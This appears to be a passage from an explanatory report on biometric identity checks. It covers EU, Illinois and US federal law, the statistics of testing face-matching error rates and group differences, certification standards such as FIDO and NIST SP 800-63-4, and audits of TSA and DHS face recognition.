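The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and usually lets the person ask for human review. The review has to be genuine. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, after finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

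A newer EU law on platform work goes further for couriers and drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it bans platforms from identifying workers by searching a biometric database. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It does not apply in Britain, where Manjang worked.

### Verification and identification in the EU AI Act

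The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies remote biometric identification systems as high-risk. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing them with a database. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a passport gate or a bank's selfie check is not high-risk on this ground.

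The distinction makes sense for surveillance, because one camera can search for thousands of people who do not know it is there. It is less useful for judging the harm from a wrong rejection, since Manjang's selfie check and the fingerprint check in Jharkhand were both one-to-one comparisons.

Searches at a boarding gate are harder to classify. A passenger who stops and looks into a camera is actively involved, even if the software then searches a gallery. It is much less clear whether a passenger filmed by a walk-through camera is actively involved.

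The Act bans law enforcement from using real-time remote identification in public spaces, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. It does not count border control areas as public spaces. Buolamwini and colleagues describe the ban too broadly, as a ban on live face recognition in public spaces.

For high-risk remote identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this at borders. The second person adds less protection if both see the software's result first.

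The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for biometric systems until as late as December 2027, so the original date may change. The Act as passed gives the EES and the EU's other large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

### The Illinois biometric privacy act

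In the United States, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to tell people in writing why it is collecting their biometric data and for how long, and to get their written consent. People can sue without showing that they suffered any harm. The damages are $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without consent was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days a year could then claim $500,000 for 500 violations. In August 2024 the state changed the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company, which reduces that claim to $1,000. The same amendment lets people give consent with an electronic signature.

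The act does not cover many of the checks in airports and banks, because it exempts government agencies and financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law. An Illinois appeals court has also held that Apple does not collect the face and fingerprint data that customers store on their own phones. The act deals with consent rather than accuracy, so a customer who agreed to a selfie check and then failed it has no right under the act to a second review.

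### Bills in the US Congress

The main bill on airport face checks is the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which Senator Merkley and other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would put travellers' right to refuse into law. According to EPIC, it would also stop TSA from treating people worse for refusing.

Biometric Update wrote that the bill would make an officer's check the default, with face recognition only for travellers who opt in, while EPIC (2025) described a right to opt out. The difference matters because passengers who miss the sign would have their faces scanned under an opt-out rule, as happened to many of AJL's respondents, but not under an opt-in rule.

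A Senate committee was due to consider the bill on 30 July 2025 but removed it from the agenda that morning. *Facial Recognition Bill Pulled from Senate Commerce Business Meeting* (2025), a notice from AAAE, an association of airport executives, says that airports, airlines and technology companies had asked for a delay because they feared the bill would block plans for handling more passengers. Airlines also argued that it would slow travel and weaken security, according to HSToday's *Airline Industry Lobbies Against Bill That Would Restrict TSA Use*. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed* reports that unnamed Republicans blamed TSA for the withdrawal.

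The airlines' point about speed depends on how many people would refuse. A CAT-2 check takes 23 seconds on average. If one traveller in 20 refused and needed an extra 20 seconds, the average would rise by one second. The effect could be much larger under an opt-in rule, because everyone who said nothing would get the manual check.

LegiScan's page *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September 2026.

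Two other proposals go further. In February 2026 Merkley, two other senators and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a bill to ban CBP and the immigration enforcement agency ICE from using face recognition and make them delete the data they have collected, according to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). That would end the compulsory photographs at the border, or at least the use of software to compare them. In September Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader bill to prohibit all federal agencies from using the technology, as reported in IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.

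## How are these systems tested and audited?

Testers can run matching software on stored photographs, send volunteers through a copy of a checkpoint, or measure a system while real travellers and customers use it. Only the third method shows how a check performs in everyday use, and it is the least common. Most technical standards describe how to measure errors but set no limit on them. A few rules set limits, but many tests involve too few people to show whether a product meets them. Outside auditors can examine a US government agency's identity checks and recommend changes, but they cannot order the agency to make them.

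### Photographs, volunteers and real users

The main international standard on biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations.

A technology evaluation, such as NIST's, tests every product on the same stored photographs. The tester can use millions of them and repeat the test when a new version arrives. But the collection leaves out anyone the camera failed to photograph, and the test can't show whether people understand the machine's instructions or what threshold an airport will choose.

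A scenario test includes the camera, the instructions and the person. Because the tester knows who each volunteer is, they can tell which rejections are wrong. However, volunteers have no flight to catch, and those who live near a test site may differ from an airport's passengers. A test with a few thousand people can reveal a fault that affects one person in 50, but probably not one that affects one in 100,000.

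Some tests use both live volunteers and stored pictures. For an earlier round of its remote identity tests, DHS took selfies of 1,633 volunteers and then ran 16 companies' software on the stored pictures. Nobody had a suitable collection of selfies and identity documents from the same people in mid-2023, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, so DHS had to build one. The companies sent their software to the laboratory, which ran it offline to protect the volunteers' privacy.

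An operational test measures how many real users get through and how long they take. Checking which decisions were right is harder, because nobody knows for certain who is genuine unless undercover testers are among the travellers. Agencies seldom send such testers or publish the results. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that accuracy had improved in laboratory research but that gaps remained in knowledge of real-world performance.

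### How many trials show that an error is rare?

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester needs about 30,000 comparisons between different people, with no false matches, to show that a system's false match rate (FMR) is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million such comparisons. Both figures come from what statisticians call the rule of three.

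Each false match makes the test longer:

| False matches seen | Highest plausible rate | Comparisons needed to show an FMR below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular academic collection, has only 3,000 pairs of photos of different people, so even a perfect result shows only that the false match rate (FMR) is below 1 in 1,000. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, used the collection to test whether age-estimation software can also recognise people, and reported the main results at an FMR of 1 per cent because there were too few pairs to measure an FMR of 0.01 per cent reliably.

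A product also has to be much better than the required limit to pass reliably. If its false match rate (FMR) is actually 1 in 50,000, it has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 comparisons without a false match. It would need an FMR of about 1 in 300,000 to have a 90 per cent chance.

Testers can get many comparisons from few people by pairing every volunteer with every other. For example, 245 volunteers give 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, almost exactly the number required by the rule of three. But these pairs are not independent. One person whose face resembles many others can cause several false matches, and a group without such a person will make the software look more accurate than it is. Testers commonly address this with the bootstrap, the random resampling that Fatima and colleagues used in the GSA study, which shows how much the error rate depends on who took part.

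False rejections that recur for the same person cause a similar problem. If *N* people make *m* attempts each and the correlation between one person's attempts is *r*, the test is worth about

*N* × *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

independent attempts. With 245 people, ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,450 attempts are worth about 445. More attempts by the same people would add little, so the tester should recruit more people.

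### How many people show a gap between groups?

Comparing groups takes even more volunteers. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does (the power). For two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

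A test needs about 2,300 people per group (7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001) to distinguish a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, but only about 210 per group to distinguish 1 per cent from 6 per cent.

DHS tested TSA's equipment with more than 1,600 volunteers, so it could realistically aim to detect differences of 5 percentage points or more. But if it had split 1,600 people into two equal groups, it would have had only about a 38 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 1 to 2 per cent. The actual groups were mostly smaller, which made the chance even lower.

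A difference of 5 percentage points takes more people to detect when failures are more common. The face detection step in Touchless ID failed for 7 per cent of volunteers, and telling 7 per cent from 12 per cent takes about 540 people in each group.

Although DHS detected no difference, ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* says the department would keep monitoring CBP's systems because of the 5-point limit. DHS also planned to work on usability after finding that people aged 61 and over took a few seconds longer. Monitoring will help only if DHS adds enough participants, because repeating the test at the same size and looking at each result separately would leave the same limit in place.

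Testing many groups also makes false findings more likely. A tester who makes ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. At the 0.5 per cent level, telling 1 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 3,900 people per group instead of 2,300.

False match rates are easier to compare across groups because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Detecting the difference between a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and one of 3 in 10,000 takes about 78,000 pairs in each group, which 400 people can supply. A careful tester would want more people, since each person appears in many pairs. Even so, a test the size of DHS's could reveal large gaps in false matches, which are usually the larger demographic problem, while missing a doubling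 of false non-matches.

### Standards that set a method or a limit

A buyer needs to know whether a product has met a limit or has only been through a standard test. The main documents differ in this respect:

| Document | What it covers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1:2021 | Measuring and reporting error rates | None |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 | Differences between groups | None |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023 | Testing liveness detection | None |
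| NIST SP 800-63-4 (2025) | Identity proofing and login for US government services | FMR of 1 in 10,000 |
| EU Decision 2019/329 | Face verification in the Entry/Exit System (EES) | FMR of 1 in 2,000 and FNMR below 1% |
| FIDO certification | Biometric logins and remote face checks | Depends on the level |

ISO/IEC 19795-1 defines the error rates and explains how to calculate them. A tester who follows it reports false accepts and false rejects at the same threshold, so a company cannot quote one at a strict setting and the other at a lenient one. ISO/IEC 19795-10 describes several ways to measure group differences, including comparing each group with a fixed benchmark, which the tester has to choose.

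Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, testers report separate results for each type of fake, such as a particular kind of mask, so a company cannot hide a weakness against masks behind good results on printed photographs. But a company that advertises "compliance" with this standard may mean only that a laboratory followed the method. The buyer still has to ask which fakes the laboratory used and how many got through.

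NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4, limit the FMR for login to 1 in 10,000, down from 1 in 1,000 in the previous edition. NIST tightened the limit because the technology had improved and to bring the rule closer to standards such as FIDO's, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Marshalkin's summary of the final text describes the FMR limit as compulsory and an FNMR below 5 per cent as only a recommendation. A service can therefore comply while rejecting many of its honest users.

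Marshalkin, who works for the identity company Sumsub, also reports a fairness rule that no demographic group's error rate may be more than 25 per cent worse than the whole population's. Compliance is very hard to verify with volunteers. If the overall false non-match rate is known to be exactly 1 per cent, showing that a group's rate has reached 1.25 per cent takes about 13,000 people from that group, at the usual significance and power. A test with a few hundred people would find only much larger breaches.

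According to Marshalkin, the EU's limits for the EES are legally binding. They are looser than NIST's on false matches but stricter on false non-matches, which suits a border with long queues and officers present. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the working system meets the limits.

NIST's face recognition tests do not certify anything, and a company that ranks first in them has not shown that its complete login service meets SP 800-63-4. The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit, does certify services against the SP 800-63 guidelines. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara had released criteria for the new edition by July 2026.

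### FIDO certification

The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, certifies both the biometric part of login devices and the face checks used in remote identity proofing. A laboratory that it has approved tests each product with volunteers. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set these limits:

| Certificate | Test subjects | False accepts | False rejects | Successes for any type of fake |
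|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Login, level 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Login, level 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Login, level 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Remote face check, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Remote face check, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% |

For the last row, the false reject limit is 5 per cent if the software reads the digital photograph from a document's chip and 7 per cent if it uses a picture of the document.

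The requirements are inconsistent on false accepts. Their table gives the limits shown here, but the text gives limits of 1 per cent at level 1+ and 0.01 per cent at level 2. The table is probably right, because its limits fit the size of the tests. Pairing 25 people gives 300 comparisons, which is enough to show a rate below 1 per cent by the rule of three. Pairing 245 people gives enough to show 0.01 per cent.

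At levels 1 and 2, the company must also declare a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, based on its own data. The laboratory reviews the company's report and checks whether the laboratory's own results are consistent with the claim. This check is weak because it uses only 25 subjects. A product with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times worse than declared, would produce no false accepts in 300 independent comparisons about 74 per cent of the time. A buyer who cares about impostors should therefore prefer a "plus" certificate.

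A test with 245 subjects may involve fewer than 245 people, because up to four fingers from one person can count as separate subjects when testing fingerprint products. The FIDO Alliance also requires only 80 per cent confidence that a product meets its limits, rather than the usual 95. Both choices make testing cheaper but the results less certain.

The rules are strict in other ways. If every attempt in a transaction fails to capture an image, that counts as a false reject, so a company can't improve its score by refusing to process difficult faces. False accepts and false rejects must be measured at the same match threshold. The rules also account for people who enrol several fingers, since each finger gives an impostor another chance. The combined false accept rate may not exceed 1 in 10,000, so a phone that accepts any of five fingers needs a rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each.

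The liveness test uses 15 subjects, six simpler types of fake and eight harder ones. Remote face checks must also stop at least 96 per cent of all attacks combined and allow at most five transactions. Even under these rules, if the most effective fake succeeds 7 per cent of the time and tries are independent, an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting in within five tries. Login levels 1 and 1+ permit a 15 per cent success rate, which would raise that chance to 56 per cent.

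Companies can choose an additional test of group differences, in which false rejections must stay below 6 per cent in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups, with at least 50 people per group. The FIDO Alliance set this limit slightly above its general one so that products would seldom fail by chance. But a system could still pass if it always rejected two people in a group of 50, a rate of 4 per cent. The test also doesn't measure false accepts, so a phone might be certified even if strangers from one group could unlock it far more easily than strangers from other groups.

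### Tests for injection attacks

Standards for injection attacks are newer and less settled, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover these attacks. The FIDO Alliance requires companies selling remote face checks to document their defences against injection. A laboratory checks that the documents meet this requirement but does not have to attack the product. The Alliance says that future versions of the requirements may include penetration tests.

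Europe has gone further with CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for evaluating these defences. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. iProov (2025), a British company that sells face checks, says it passed testing against the European specification at "Level 4 (High)" in September 2025. Ingenium Biometrics, an accredited laboratory, did the testing. This is better evidence than a company's internal test, but the announcement doesn't include the number of attempted attacks, so a buyer cannot work out how high the true success rate of attacks might be.

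SP 800-63-4 also introduced requirements for protection against injection attacks, and Kantara's new criteria include them. Buyers can therefore ask for evidence of this protection, which the previous guidelines did not cover. They should still ask when the laboratory tested the system, since attackers can use software developed since then.

### Arguments against fixed limits

Some specialists object that a limit on one error means little without a limit on the other. In a comment that NIST (2020) published while revising its guidelines, one commenter called the old limit of 10 per cent for successful fakes "far too high" and suggested 0.1 per cent, measured over at least 1,000 tests, together with a limit of 5 per cent on false non-matches. However, 1,000 tests are too few to confirm a rate of 0.1 per cent. Even if every attack failed, they would show only that the success rate is below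 0.3 per cent. Confirming 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 attacks with no successes.

The same comment separates attacks that stay much the same from those that keep changing, such as the use of stolen or synthetic digital images. A laboratory can prepare a fixed set of masks and printouts, but a product that blocks them all may fail against next year's image generator. This is a good reason for certificates to expire, but not for having no limit, because a product that fails against last year's attacks is unsafe however it handles newer ones.

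Another objection is cost. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), an international group that writes security requirements for biometric products, told NIST that its guidance does not require full compliance with ISO/IEC 19795-1 because it wants to keep performance tests affordable. A small company may well be unable to recruit thousands of people to test each new version. But a cheaper test supports a weaker claim, and the certificate should make that clear.

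Limits can also fall behind the technology. The limit of 1 in 1,000 in NIST's previous guidelines lasted about eight years from 2017, while face matching improved enormously. The FIDO Alliance revises its rules more often, and sometimes loosens them. In 2017 it planned a limit of 3 per cent on false rejections, which it relaxed to 5 per cent in 2020. People from a university, the Alliance itself, Amazon and iProov edited the current version. Companies that make the products know what is achievable, but they also benefit from limits they can meet.

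The best argument for independent tests is that companies often misjudge their own thresholds. In the DHS test with 1,633 volunteers, companies were supposed to set their thresholds for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. When the impostors were random strangers, four of 14 systems had an FMR at least three times too high and five had one at least three times too low. When DHS used impostors of similar age and the same sex and race, ten systems were too permissive and only two were in the expected range. Many companies that declare a compliant threshold in good faith will therefore be wrong. Biometric Update reports that only one of the 16 systems entered met all the benchmarks.

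### Who may inspect a government check?

Auditors of US government systems have considerable access but little power to enforce changes. The Government Accountability Office reports to Congress and can demand records from agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general works inside the department and can obtain records, interview staff, and send undercover testers through checkpoints. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can see agency records, including classified ones, but its conclusions are only advisory.

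The US Commission on Civil Rights, an independent federal body, studied face recognition in three departments, receiving written answers from them and visiting the DHS test site in Maryland. Its report, *Civil Rights Implications of FRT* (2024), found that no federal law or regulation expressly authorised or limited the federal government's use of the technology, and that there was no standard federal policy as of July 2024. Auditors of systems such as TSA's have therefore often had to judge an agency against its own policies, which it can change or withdraw.

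DHS also has internal reviewers, but their work has had gaps. A separate audit of the department's AI governance by its inspector general found that the privacy office had no formal process for identifying, prioritising or following up its compliance reviews. An internal check in 2024 had found several incomplete reviews, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing the risks of AI but had not finished it, and both offices were short of resources. The inspector general recommended that DHS formally track reviews and assign enough staff for continuing oversight. In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss nearly all of the civil rights office's staff, which made the staffing recommendation much harder to carry out.

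PCLOB was also weakened in January 2025, when the president removed three of its members, leaving one member and no quorum. Its work on TSA therefore appeared as a staff report. Its *Events and Press* page shows that it was still publishing in 2026, with a staff report on foreign intelligence surveillance.

Private services face less public scrutiny. A bank may have its selfie check tested thoroughly, but it usually decides whether to share the results outside the company. European data protection regulators can demand information and inspect premises, but they examine whether the processing is lawful and may never measure an error rate.

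### What became of the recommendations?

PCLOB's staff asked TSA to test its face checks with impostors, which would help to show how many get through, the largest gap in the evidence. They also asked TSA to set a standard for how far error rates may differ between groups. This would require TSA to state what difference it considers unacceptable before seeing the results.

The inspector general's classified tests with false IDs have partly met the first request, but they do not replace regular testing by TSA, which could show whether a new algorithm or threshold made the checks better or worse. There is no public sign that TSA has adopted a standard on group differences. According to the passage of the staff report that EPIC quotes, TSA also had not published a schedule for privacy reviews or promised to report violations to its overseers.

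DHS said in January 2025 that it would evaluate new face detection algorithms for Touchless ID and planned to introduce them later that year, Biometric Update reported. DHS does not appear to have published a follow-up test with the same groups to show whether the new algorithms narrowed the nine-point spread.

Audits also take time. The public summary of the inspector general's audit of TSA's face checks came out about 20 months after the audit began, and TSA kept installing machines in the meantime. By the time auditors report a fault, an agency may have spread it to many more airports or replaced the software that caused it.

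An agency's statement that it has carried out a recommendation is weak evidence that it did. In a different audit, undercover investigators tried to take simulated weapons and explosives through TSA checkpoints. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, told lawmakers that the department had implemented all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* and The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Accused of Jaw Dropping National Security Blunder*. Almost five months after the report, TSA had not sent its required response. That audit did not involve face checks, but the same inspector general follows up on the one that does.

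Some recommendations lead to changes. In 2020 GAO found that CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners to see whether they protected passengers' photographs, and recommended a plan to audit them all. By October 2025 CBP had carried out 14 such audits. Progress on this recommendation was easy to verify because anyone with the records could count the audits. A recommendation to "monitor" differences between groups is harder to check unless it states how many people the agency must test and how large a gap requires action.

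### Arguments against publishing results

Agencies argue that publishing weaknesses would help criminals. DHS was probably right to withhold details of its early document tests, since a forger would benefit from knowing which product misses which kind of fake licence.

DHS gives companies aliases, which may encourage those that fear a bad result to take part. But buyers can't tell which company sells a system that rejected more than half of its genuine users, since that company has no reason to identify itself. NIST publishes developers' names, and its one-to-one test still had 451 developers in October 2026. Naming companies doesn't seem to deter them from testing a matching algorithm, although they may be more cautious about a full product.

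Security is a much weaker reason to withhold data on errors that affect honest people, because an impostor gains little from learning that a checkpoint rejects older travellers more often than younger ones. When DHS announced its January 2025 results, it said it was presenting "more information than ever previously shared", Nextgov reported. TSA could go further by regularly publishing how many travellers its machines fail to photograph or match at each airport. To break these figures down by age, sex and skin tone, it would have to record those details for a sample of passengers, though its current checks don't need them.
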